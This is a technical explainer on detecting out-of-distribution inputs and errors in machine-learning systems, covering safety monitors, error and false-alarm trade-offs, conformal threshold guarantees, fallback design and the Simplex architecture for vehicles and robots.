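The numerator of this fraction depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. A network trained only on familiar classes has no data about them, so detectors use a substitute.

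Softmax probability, entropy and energy are all computed from the logits, and the paper argues that they measure whether the label is unclear. The label can be unclear even when the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the labelled objects, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, and networks are more uncertain about them. When the researchers compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 60%. Unfamiliar inputs can also seem to have a clear label, and on images of striped textures the same kinds of score did about as well as guessing.

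Feature-based methods test whether an input's features are unusual. The first problem is feature collapse, described earlier, in which unfamiliar inputs may have the same features as familiar ones. When a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 54%.

The second problem is that the detector can't identify which features separate the two groups, even when some do. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance without knowing what the system will encounter.

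Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to detect when the network confidently assigns them to a known class. In one experiment, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many images of dogs as trucks. Its confidence was nearly the same as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Nothing in the training had rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes dogs from trucks. Mahalanobis distance could catch the dogs only if the network's features still differed between dogs and trucks, and an ensemble could catch them only if its members disagreed about them.

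### Attempts to fix the problem

One remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain on a separate collection of unfamiliar images. In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the images in the collection. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with changed appearance, because the network had learned to be uncertain about images it could otherwise have classified correctly.

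Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class works if engineers can collect examples similar to what the system will meet, which is difficult for a system used on open roads.

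A generative model learns the density of the familiar data, p(x | familiar). This is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so a better density model can be a worse detector. In an example from the paper, familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true familiar density gives −3 and 3 the same score, because the density is symmetric around 0. Its AUROC is about 86%. A detector that scores larger values as more suspicious gets 92%, because the unfamiliar values are shifted upward, but finding that direction requires information about the unfamiliar data.

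The paper also rejects epistemic uncertainty as a solution. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with a last-layer Laplace approximation, more training data made OOD detection worse.

### Replies to the argument

The argument about epistemic uncertainty is too general because it assumes that familiar data eventually determine everything that affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs. This assumption fails in Young's example with two regions, where a correct Bayesian model remains uncertain about the second region however much data it gets from the first. The argument is stronger against approximations that treat only a few weights as uncertain, such as the last-layer method in the experiment. In practice, Hofman and colleagues found that several ensemble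 methods detected far OOD images better than a single network did, even with more than a million training images.

Some poor results come from faulty test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that a widely used near OOD benchmark included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised AUROC from 33% to 91%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the wrong-questions argument, and it also reports a gap between ordinary detectors and ones with access to OOD data.

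Li, Lu and colleagues also call part of the error irreducible, but their test cannot establish this. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar inputs from those of unfamiliar ones, and treated its remaining error as the limit for every feature-based method. For the largest network, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost.

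The central point still holds despite these objections, because a network can give an image of a dog the same features and confidence as an image of a truck. How often this happens has to be measured for each application. A score can also be a useful proxy for the right quantity, as the better results on far OOD images show.

### Judging a monitor by the model's errors

Guérin and colleagues see OOD detection only as a stand-in for finding errors. They would judge a safety monitor by the errors it rejects, regardless of where the inputs came from. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, and therefore different ideal monitors, but an OOD test labels the same images as unfamiliar for every network.

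The researchers tested the difference with three training datasets, each paired with nine sets of OOD images. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three had changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three had been altered to fool the network. Using two network architectures brought the total to 54 scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers calculated how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch and how many correct predictions it would reject.

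A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can still reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. One classifier has a published accuracy of 93.7% on original images and 55.2% on brightened ones. Given 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector would accept all the originals and reject all the brightened images, for an AUROC of 100%. Used to flag errors, it would discard 552 correct predictions and accept 63 wrong ones.

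The researchers also compared six real monitors, including softmax probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a bounding-box method. The bounding-box method groups similar training images, records the range of each feature in a group to form a box, and rejects an input that falls outside every box for its predicted class. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that OOD tests did not identify the best monitor for detecting errors.

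They also recommend removing misclassified training images before fitting a monitor, which produced better monitors in their experiments, because otherwise the monitor learns to treat those images' features as safe. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) allows the same filtering in a newer version of the bounding-box method, which replaces the yes-or-no decision with a count of how many features fall outside their usual range.

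How well a monitor performs depends on whether it is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. The paper counts this as a detection failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may be right about many of these pairs, and a monitor meant to flag wrong answers should accept those.

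Dario and colleagues describe a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, which also suits regressors, where a small error may not matter. However, an uncertainty score does not become more reliable when it is used to detect inputs outside this scope instead of unfamiliar inputs. If a classifier confidently labels an unfamiliar input, such as a dog, as a truck, a confidence threshold misses both the unfamiliar input and the error.

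### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

Li, Sha and colleagues propose testing a classifier on familiar and unfamiliar images together, with two scores and a threshold for each. One score measures how familiar the input is, and the other how likely the predicted label is to be right. The system uses a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can be extended to data that includes unfamiliar images. Accepting an unfamiliar image then counts as an error, just like accepting a wrong label on a familiar one. Coverage is the share of familiar images accepted. When several pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, the measure uses the pair with the lowest error rate.

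The table shows this joint AURC for a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for a large vision transformer, pretrained with DINOv3, on ImageNet. Lower values are better. ReAct, the second score, clips unusually large feature values before computing the logits. SURE+, the paper's training method, combines blended and distorted training images with an average of the network's weights over time.

| Training and scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
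|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax only | 20.2% | 36.8% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary training, softmax and ReAct | 20.0% | 33.1% | 14.6% | 3.9% |
| SURE+, softmax only | 17.3% | 31.4% | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| SURE+, softmax and ReAct | 16.9% | 28.4% | 14.5% | 3.2% |

The near and far columns can't be compared directly, because the error rate also depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the mixture. Comparing scores within each column, the researchers conclude that adding a second score helps substantially with far OOD images but only marginally with near ones. This is true of CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet, ReAct lowered the error rate by 13% for near images, not much less than the 18% for far ones. On CIFAR-100, better training helped more than adding ReAct, partly because it raised the classifier's accuracy from 77% to 82%.

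The joint measure favours two scores because it uses the thresholds that work best on the test labels, and one option is to ignore the second score. Adding a score can therefore never make the result worse. In a more realistic experiment, the thresholds were chosen using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested on handwritten digits. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. F1, where higher is better, was 24.4% for softmax alone, 24.9% for ReAct alone and 26.0% for both. With the best thresholds for the digits, the two scores together would have reached 31.9%. Using both scores therefore raised F1 by 1.1 percentage points over ReAct alone, while choosing the thresholds on a different kind of unfamiliar data lowered it by 5.9 points.

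### Evidence from ultrasound scans

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used fetal ultrasound scans to test uncertainty methods on natural shifts. Their main classifier identifies whether a scan shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They also trained classifiers on the same 8,963 scans to identify the scanner, the image type or the mother's weight group. For each of the four tasks, they used eight uncertainty methods with five random starts each, training 160 networks in total.

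The scans used to test changes in appearance showed the same body parts but came from another hospital dataset and from African clinics with less advanced equipment. With almost every method, the scanner classifier's uncertainty detected these scans best. A likely reason is that telling scanners apart depends on texture and noise, which a body-part classifier can largely ignore.

The inputs with changed content were scans of other body parts. The body-part classifier was clearly best on scans from the original dataset, but the scanner classifier was slightly ahead on scans from the second dataset, possibly because some of those came from different probes or procedures.

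The body-part classifier's own uncertainty was generally better than the scanner classifier's for deciding which body-part predictions to reject on both sets of scans with changed appearance, even though it was worse at detecting the shift. A scan from a new machine may look different and still be easy to classify. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a method by its OOD detection if the aim is to notice that the data have changed and the model needs retraining, and by how well it rejects errors if the aim is to refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

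The problem affects tabular data as well as images. *Trust Issues* (2020) concluded that uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs in medical data.

### Deliberately altered inputs

An attacker can defeat an uncertainty score by making small changes to an input that cause a confident error. In a linear classifier with 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every feature by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by 5, which can turn a confidence of 50% into 99.3%. An attacker who knows how the uncertainty score is calculated can also choose changes that keep it low. Good results on fog, new cameras or new classes are therefore not evidence that the score will withstand a deliberate attack.

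## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The best trade-off between missed errors and false alarms depends on how often the model is wrong and on what errors and rejections cost.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for judging a monitor. In the simple version that Dario and colleagues use, each is a share of all inputs:

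| Measure | The model's output is | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | wrong | rejects it |
| Residual hazard | wrong | accepts it |
| Availability cost | correct | rejects it |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Safety gain divided by the error rate is the share of errors the monitor catches. Availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

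A low residual hazard means little unless the availability cost is also known. When Dario and colleagues added mild noise to their runway images, their OOD monitor cut the residual hazard from 31.9% to zero, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. On the original images, their three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, at an availability cost of 31.1%. The monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct detections, so the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have lowered the residual hazard to 12.0%. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

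Counting single images can also make a monitor look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues define more general measures that compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. They simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise in the camera images. The monitor checked image contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame, and any alarm stopped the car.

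| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

The monitor prevented half of the accidents, but one false alarm was enough to stop the car for the rest of the drive. Rejections can even reduce safety. If a drone making an emergency landing rejects a good site, it may have to open its parachute over a worse one.

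### Why most alarms can be false

When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the monitor catches 90% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, flag actual errors. The monitor is still useful because it lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 1% to 0.11%. Of all outputs, 0.9% are errors it catches (the safety gain), 0.1% are errors it misses (the residual hazard) and 9.9% are correct outputs it flags (the availability cost).

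With the same monitor, half of the alarms would be real if 10% of the outputs were wrong, and 90% would be real if half of the outputs were wrong. A test set with a higher error rate than in operation therefore makes alarms look more trustworthy than they will be. At an error rate of 1%, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real.

An operator who gets eleven false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the alarms. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, monitor robots controlled by large neural networks. They limit missed failures and false alarms, and they also bound the probability that an alarm is real.

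### Choosing the threshold by cost

If engineers can put a price on errors and rejections, Chow's rule gives the threshold. It goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. On average, accepting an output costs its error probability p times the cost of an error. Rejecting it has a fixed cost, so rejection is cheaper when:

p > cost of rejecting / cost of an error

If the loss is 1 for a rejection and 50 for an error, the monitor should reject outputs with an error probability above 2%. This assumes that the fallback never fails. If it fails 1% of the time, and the loss from a failure is the same as from an error, the expected loss from rejecting is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 3%.

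Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a classifier's estimated error probability is 1% but the true figure is 4%, the monitor will accept an output at an expected cost of 2 when rejecting it would cost 1. Without calibrated probabilities, engineers can compare the total cost of different thresholds on held-out data.

At these prices, the monitor in the table above costs 500 for the 10 missed errors, at 50 each, plus 1,080 for the rejections, or 1,580 in total. Using no monitor would cost 5,000. If each error cost only 10, the monitor would cost 1,180, more than the 1,000 for using none.

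Errors can also differ in severity. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. Suppose these errors carry penalties of 500 and 10, and rejecting a label carries a penalty of 1. If there is a 1% chance that a "30" is really a stop sign, accepting it has an expected penalty of 5, so the monitor should reject it. If there is a 5% chance that a "20" is really a 30, accepting it has an expected penalty of only 0.5, so the monitor should accept it even though it is five times as likely to be wrong.

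### Guaranteeing an error rate

When nobody can agree on how to weigh errors against false alarms, engineers can set a maximum error rate instead. A threshold chosen because it meets this limit on held-out data may still exceed it on new data, since the best of many thresholds may have done well partly by luck.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv published a method for setting a threshold that limits the error rate among accepted outputs. The engineer chooses a maximum error rate, such as 1%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. For each threshold tested, the method counts the errors among the accepted held-out examples and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. It searches for the threshold that accepts the most outputs while keeping this bound within the chosen maximum.

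Suppose one threshold accepts 1,000 held-out examples, of which five are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, and its 95% upper bound is 1.05%. If the method tests ten thresholds, it divides the 5% chance of a mistaken bound among them, so each bound needs 99.5% confidence. The upper bound for this threshold then rises to about 1.4%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the method must test a stricter threshold.

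Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss. It requires a loss that never increases as the monitor gets stricter. Residual hazard meets this condition. The error rate among accepted outputs does not, because rejecting more outputs can raise it. If k of n held-out examples are wrong and accepted, the method chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies:

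(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ maximum residual hazard

With 999 examples and a maximum of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine errors. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new output is wrong and accepted. This guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stricter, because it limits the chance that the engineer's particular held-out set produces too loose a threshold.

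For systems that need limits on both misses and false alarms, Podolinsky and colleagues use Learn-then-Test, which keeps only the thresholds that satisfy both limits with a chosen confidence. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure. When the tasks resembled those used for calibration, both limits held in every certified run, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for earlier methods. The guarantee doesn't carry over to new tasks, where the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0% to 21% for the earlier methods.

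### Calibrating on failures

A few examples of failure can be enough to limit the miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use past failures to set the threshold. Suppose engineers have 19 past failures and set the threshold at the lowest uncertainty score among them, so that the monitor would have caught them all. The monitor misses the next failure only if that failure's score is lower than all 19. If the failures are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most 1/20, or 5%, by the rank argument behind split conformal prediction.

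With N failures, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), unless the monitor rejects everything. With 39 failures, the threshold can be the second-lowest score, because 2/40 is also 5%, so a single failure with an unusually low score no longer determines the threshold. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 failures were enough for a 5% miss rate with few false alarms.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the uncertainty score is, but a poor score causes many false alarms. If failures and correct outputs have the same distribution of scores, a monitor that catches 95% of failures will also reject about 95% of correct outputs.

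The 5% is also an average over possible sets of 19 failures. A threshold computed from one set has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of failures in the long run, and a 14% chance of missing more than 10%. This may be acceptable to a driver who will meet at most one dangerous situation. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because its failures may be correlated.

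### Where examples of failure come from

For a classifier, failures are wrong predictions on labelled held-out data. Testing robots and vehicles requires recordings of dangerous situations, which are harder to get. Luo and colleagues took their recordings from driving datasets and counted a situation as unsafe if another road user came too close.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches simulated or real robot runs and stops any that become unsafe. The moment of each stop serves as one example of failure. To get earlier warnings, engineers can instead use a moment several steps before the failure. The method needs only a few unsafe examples, for instance 25, and uses the same ones to build the detector and set its threshold.

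In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They trained its neural network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. They defined a fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in the heading estimate or more than 1.3 metres in the position estimate.

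The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, more than 80% of the runs the monitor flagged would have failed without it.

These results depend on the calibration and test runs having the same mix of weather and the same controller. When new failures differ from the old ones, Sinha and colleagues add the total variation distance between the two distributions to the limit on the miss rate. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

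Suppose all the calibration failures happened in rain, but 30% of new failures happen in fog and look completely different. The distance is then 0.3, and a 5% limit rises to 35%. Engineers can't calculate this distance without knowing what the new failures will look like.

### Many decisions in a row

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be far too high for a system that makes many decisions. In a system that checks 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% produces a false alarm every 33 seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one every ten hours would require a rate of about one in a million.

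Engineers can instead limit the chance of a false alarm per run. They record the highest uncertainty score from each normal run. With 99 such runs and a limit of 5%, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these scores and raise an alarm only above it. A new normal run then has at most a 5% chance of containing any false alarm, however its frames are correlated, provided the runs are exchangeable.

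*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this approach as simple but conservative. For example, if a robot's score always rises when it grips an object, the threshold has to be above that peak, which makes failures harder to detect when the score is normally lower. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run and still limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

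Missed failures can also be counted per run. Sinha and colleagues use only the first fault in each run as a data point. Later faults in the same run are probably related to the first, so counting them would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Waiting for several doubtful frames

A persistence rule raises an alarm only after several doubtful frames in a row, for example three. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.1% of frames, three in a row would occur about once a year at 30 frames a second.

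Requiring three doubtful frames in a row delays real alarms. The third frame comes 67 milliseconds after the first, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 1.3 metres in that time. Waiting for ten frames takes 300 milliseconds, or 6 metres. A persistence rule can also miss brief faults. If the monitor flags each faulty frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it flags all three frames only 73% of the time. Requiring three flags in five faulty frames raises the chance of an alarm to 99%, but the decision may take longer.

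But neighbouring frames are not independent. Suppose false alarms still affect 0.1% of all frames, but come in bursts of 30 frames. Each burst satisfies a three-frame rule, so the system has a false alarm about every 17 minutes instead of once a year. A persistence rule would have to wait more than a second to ignore these bursts. Engineers should therefore measure how long false alarms last before choosing the number of frames.

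### How much testing a claim needs

A monitor that catches every fault in a small test may still miss many in operation. If its true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all of n independent faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1% and 300 faults, this probability is 4.9%, so a test with no misses in 300 faults supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses none, the number of faults needed to support a given limit on the miss rate is about three divided by that limit. If it misses one, about 473 faults are needed to support the 1% limit at the same confidence.

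Catching 30 out of 30 faults supports only a miss rate below 9.5%, so, as Luo and colleagues stress, it can't prove that a fixed monitor's miss rate is below 5%. Their guarantee from 19 failures is consistent with this because it covers the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, not the miss rate of one particular monitor.

They calculate that the number of failures needed to certify a fixed monitor is proportional to one divided by the square of the miss rate. For a miss rate of 1%, their formula gives about 15,000. That formula is a general bound that ignores how rare misses are, and the exact calculation above needs only 300 failures.

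The faults have to be independent of each other and different from the ones used to set the threshold. 300 frames from one foggy landing are much weaker evidence than one frame from each of 300 landings. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 independent labelled outputs. To support a claim of at most one false alarm per ten hours at 95% confidence, the system would have to run for about 30 hours without one, assuming that false alarms occur independently.

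### Keeping the threshold valid

A threshold that worked at launch can become wrong as conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or in how people operate a robot as reasons a conformal guarantee may no longer hold. New tasks can have the same effect. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for robots that perform many tasks, notes that scores on new tasks may come from a different distribution than the calibration scores.

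The simplest check for drift is to track the share of outputs that the monitor rejects, which requires no labels. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, the monitor should reject about 1,080. If outputs were independent, the standard deviation would be 31, so 1,200 rejections would be a clear sign of change. Real outputs are often correlated, so it is better to compare the count with its normal day-to-day variation. Engineers can also compare the distributions of recent inputs and uncertainty scores with those from the calibration data.

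These checks can miss drift that causes confident errors. For example, the rejection rate may not change when the wind sensor described earlier ices up. Finding such errors requires regularly checking a sample of accepted outputs against correct labels.

*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues) recommends logging the monitor's decisions, studying the failures it missed and recalibrating it at set intervals. Luo and colleagues argue that recalibrating after a change need not take many examples, since most of their experiments used only about 50 unsafe ones. But a system that fails once in 1,000 hours would take 19,000 hours to produce even 19 new failures, so engineers may need simulations or deliberately difficult tests to collect enough.

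Logs can also be misleading if only accepted outputs get labels. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the labels would show ten errors among 8,920 accepted outputs, an error rate of 0.11%, although the model's true error rate is 1%. An engineer might then conclude that the model has improved and loosen the threshold. The engineer also couldn't tell how many of the 1,080 rejected outputs were false alarms.

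Labelling a random sample of the rejected outputs fixes this. If engineers label one in ten, they should find about nine errors among 108 outputs. Counting each error ten times gives an estimate of 90, which restores the correct total of 100. When the monitor refers cases to a doctor, the doctor's diagnosis can serve as the label.

Labels are harder to get when the alarm changes what happens next. If a car brakes after an alarm and doesn't collide with anything, engineers can't tell from the log whether it would have collided without the alarm. They can replay the same situation in a simulator with the monitor switched off, but for a real drive they can only estimate what would have happened.

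## Choosing and building the fallback

When a monitor rejects an output, the system needs an alternative that is safer than the output it replaces. The common fallbacks have different requirements:

| Fallback | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model or rule | add processors to a service when they are more than 60% busy | inputs that the fault has not affected |
| Slower exact solver | calculate power flows from the equations of the grid | time, correct readings and a correct mathematical model |
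| Human | a doctor reads the scan | a qualified person who is free, and time |
| Degraded mode | a car slows from 20 to 10 metres per second | a reduced task that is safe with poor predictions |
| Stop | a taxiing aircraft brakes | a place where standing still is safe |

A fallback can also be more accurate than the model it replaces. *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems* (Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues) proposes using a fast decision tree by default and switching to a slower, more accurate network when uncertainty is high.

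The right fallback depends on why the output was flagged. A backup sensor can help when a camera is faulty, but not when known objects have unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025). If the object belongs to no known class, their paper, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, advises against any recovery that depends on getting a better prediction, which leaves options such as slowing down or stopping.

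### When switching pays

In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, the monitor rejected 1,080, of which 90 were wrong. Suppose the fallback fails at a rate r, and each failure does as much harm as a wrong output. Using the rejected outputs would cause 90 failures, while replacing them causes 1,080 × r. Switching therefore reduces failures only if:

r < 90 / 1,080 = 8.3%

This limit is the share of alarms that are real. The table shows the expected number of failures in 10,000 cases, assuming that the fallback fails equally often on all inputs:

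| Fallback's failure rate | Model alone | Model with monitor and fallback | Fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 100 | 11 | 5 |
| 2% | 100 | 32 | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 118 | 1,000 |

If the fallback fails 10% of the time, the monitor makes the system worse, even though it catches 90% of the model's errors. If the fallback fails less than about 0.11% of the time, it is more reliable than the model even on the outputs that the monitor accepts. The model is then worth keeping only if the fallback is too slow or too expensive to run every time.

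If a wrong output and a failed fallback do different amounts of harm, the limit on the fallback's failure rate changes in proportion. Switching is worthwhile up to a failure rate of 42% when a wrong output is five times as harmful, and up to 4.2% when a failed fallback is twice as harmful.

Engineers have to measure the fallback's failure rate on rejected inputs, because these are often harder than average. A simpler camera model might fail on 2% of all images but on 12% of the foggy ones that trigger alarms. A fallback with a failure rate above the limit can still be useful if engineers raise the alarm threshold until a larger share of alarms correspond to actual errors. The monitor then misses more errors, however.

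### The time budget

A fallback must also finish in time. A vehicle travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², this is 40 metres, and each second of delay before braking adds another 20 metres.

If the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and its sensors can see 60 metres ahead, it needs 40 metres to brake, which leaves one second to detect a problem and switch to the fallback. A driver who needed five seconds to take over would travel 100 metres before braking. At 10 metres per second, the braking distance is only 10 metres, which leaves five seconds for detection and switching. Slowing down at the first sign of uncertainty can therefore give a slower fallback enough time to work.

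### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, combines a high-performing untrusted controller, a verifiable trusted controller, and a switch between them. The untrusted controller runs the system until the system nears an unsafe state, and then the switch gives control to the trusted one. Engineers have to verify only the trusted controller and the switch.

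The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still keep the system safe. For example, suppose the trusted controller needs 40 metres to stop a car travelling at 20 metres per second. If the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the switch has to be set to act at a distance of at least 42 metres.

Simplex does not need an uncertainty score because its switch checks a safety condition directly. It can therefore catch confident errors, provided trusted sensors can measure what the condition depends on. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synergistic Simplex* that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but do not provide deterministic safety guarantees.

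Perception Simplex, an earlier version for self-driving cars, checks a neural network's obstacle detections with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A simple geometric algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at a distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the guarantee would cover a one-metre obstacle from 40 metres away. With a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car could travel at up to 17.7 metres per second and still stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle that the LiDAR algorithm considers critical, the car brakes to a full stop.

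### Letting the two controllers share information

Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because its safety layer has no information about lanes and can treat an obstacle in the next lane as a threat. Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the neural network and the safety layer to reduce such stops.

In the first link, when a planned action would be unsafe, the safety layer sends the violated limits to the neural planner and requests a new action. The car uses the new action if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. This preserves the guarantee because every action the car takes is either verified or the trusted fallback.

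The second link passes the neural network's lane estimates to the safety layer. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores those further away. Certification standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the function that produces the information neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. If the safety layer used an image-processing step that also supplied the obstacle detector, one fault could disable both.

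The researchers tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per system and scenario. They made the neural network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
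| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither Simplex version completed a route with an obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. The driving network in CARLA could not accept external limits, so the team tested the replanning link separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. No experiment has combined the two links.

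The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane estimates, and the CARLA tests used clear weather and no other traffic. The lane assumption is the weakest, because fog or glare could disrupt lane and obstacle detection together. If a lane error alone makes the car act unsafely 10% of the time, an uncorrected obstacle error does so 80% of the time, and a lane error prevents the safety layer from correcting an obstacle error half of the time, the paper's formulas give the probability of an unsafe action when both detectors fail as 10% with Perception Simplex, 46% with Synergistic Simplex and 82% with no safety layer.

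Bansal and colleagues reply that neither Simplex version guarantees safety when lane detection fails, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They are right about the formal guarantee, but the link to lane detection still means that an error there can prevent the car from braking for an obstacle, which cannot happen with Perception Simplex.

### Keeping an escape route open

Simplex works only if the trusted controller can take over from the system's current state. A drone that loses its camera-based position estimate above a busy road may have no safe place to land. Sinha and colleagues address this by restricting what the system may do before anything fails.

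They start by defining a recovery region, a set of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely without the camera network. For a drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road. For a taxiing aircraft, it is standing still on the runway. A simple recovery policy must keep the system inside the region despite any expected disturbance, such as wind, using only the sensors that still work.

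The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. At every step it does the following:

1. It reads the camera network's estimate, the other sensors and an anomaly score.
2. If there is no alarm, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that uses only the other sensors. Both plans must begin with the same action.
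3. It checks that the fallback plan stays within the safety limits and ends in the recovery region, for every allowed disturbance and every camera error within a chosen tolerance.
4. It carries out the shared first action and returns to step 1.

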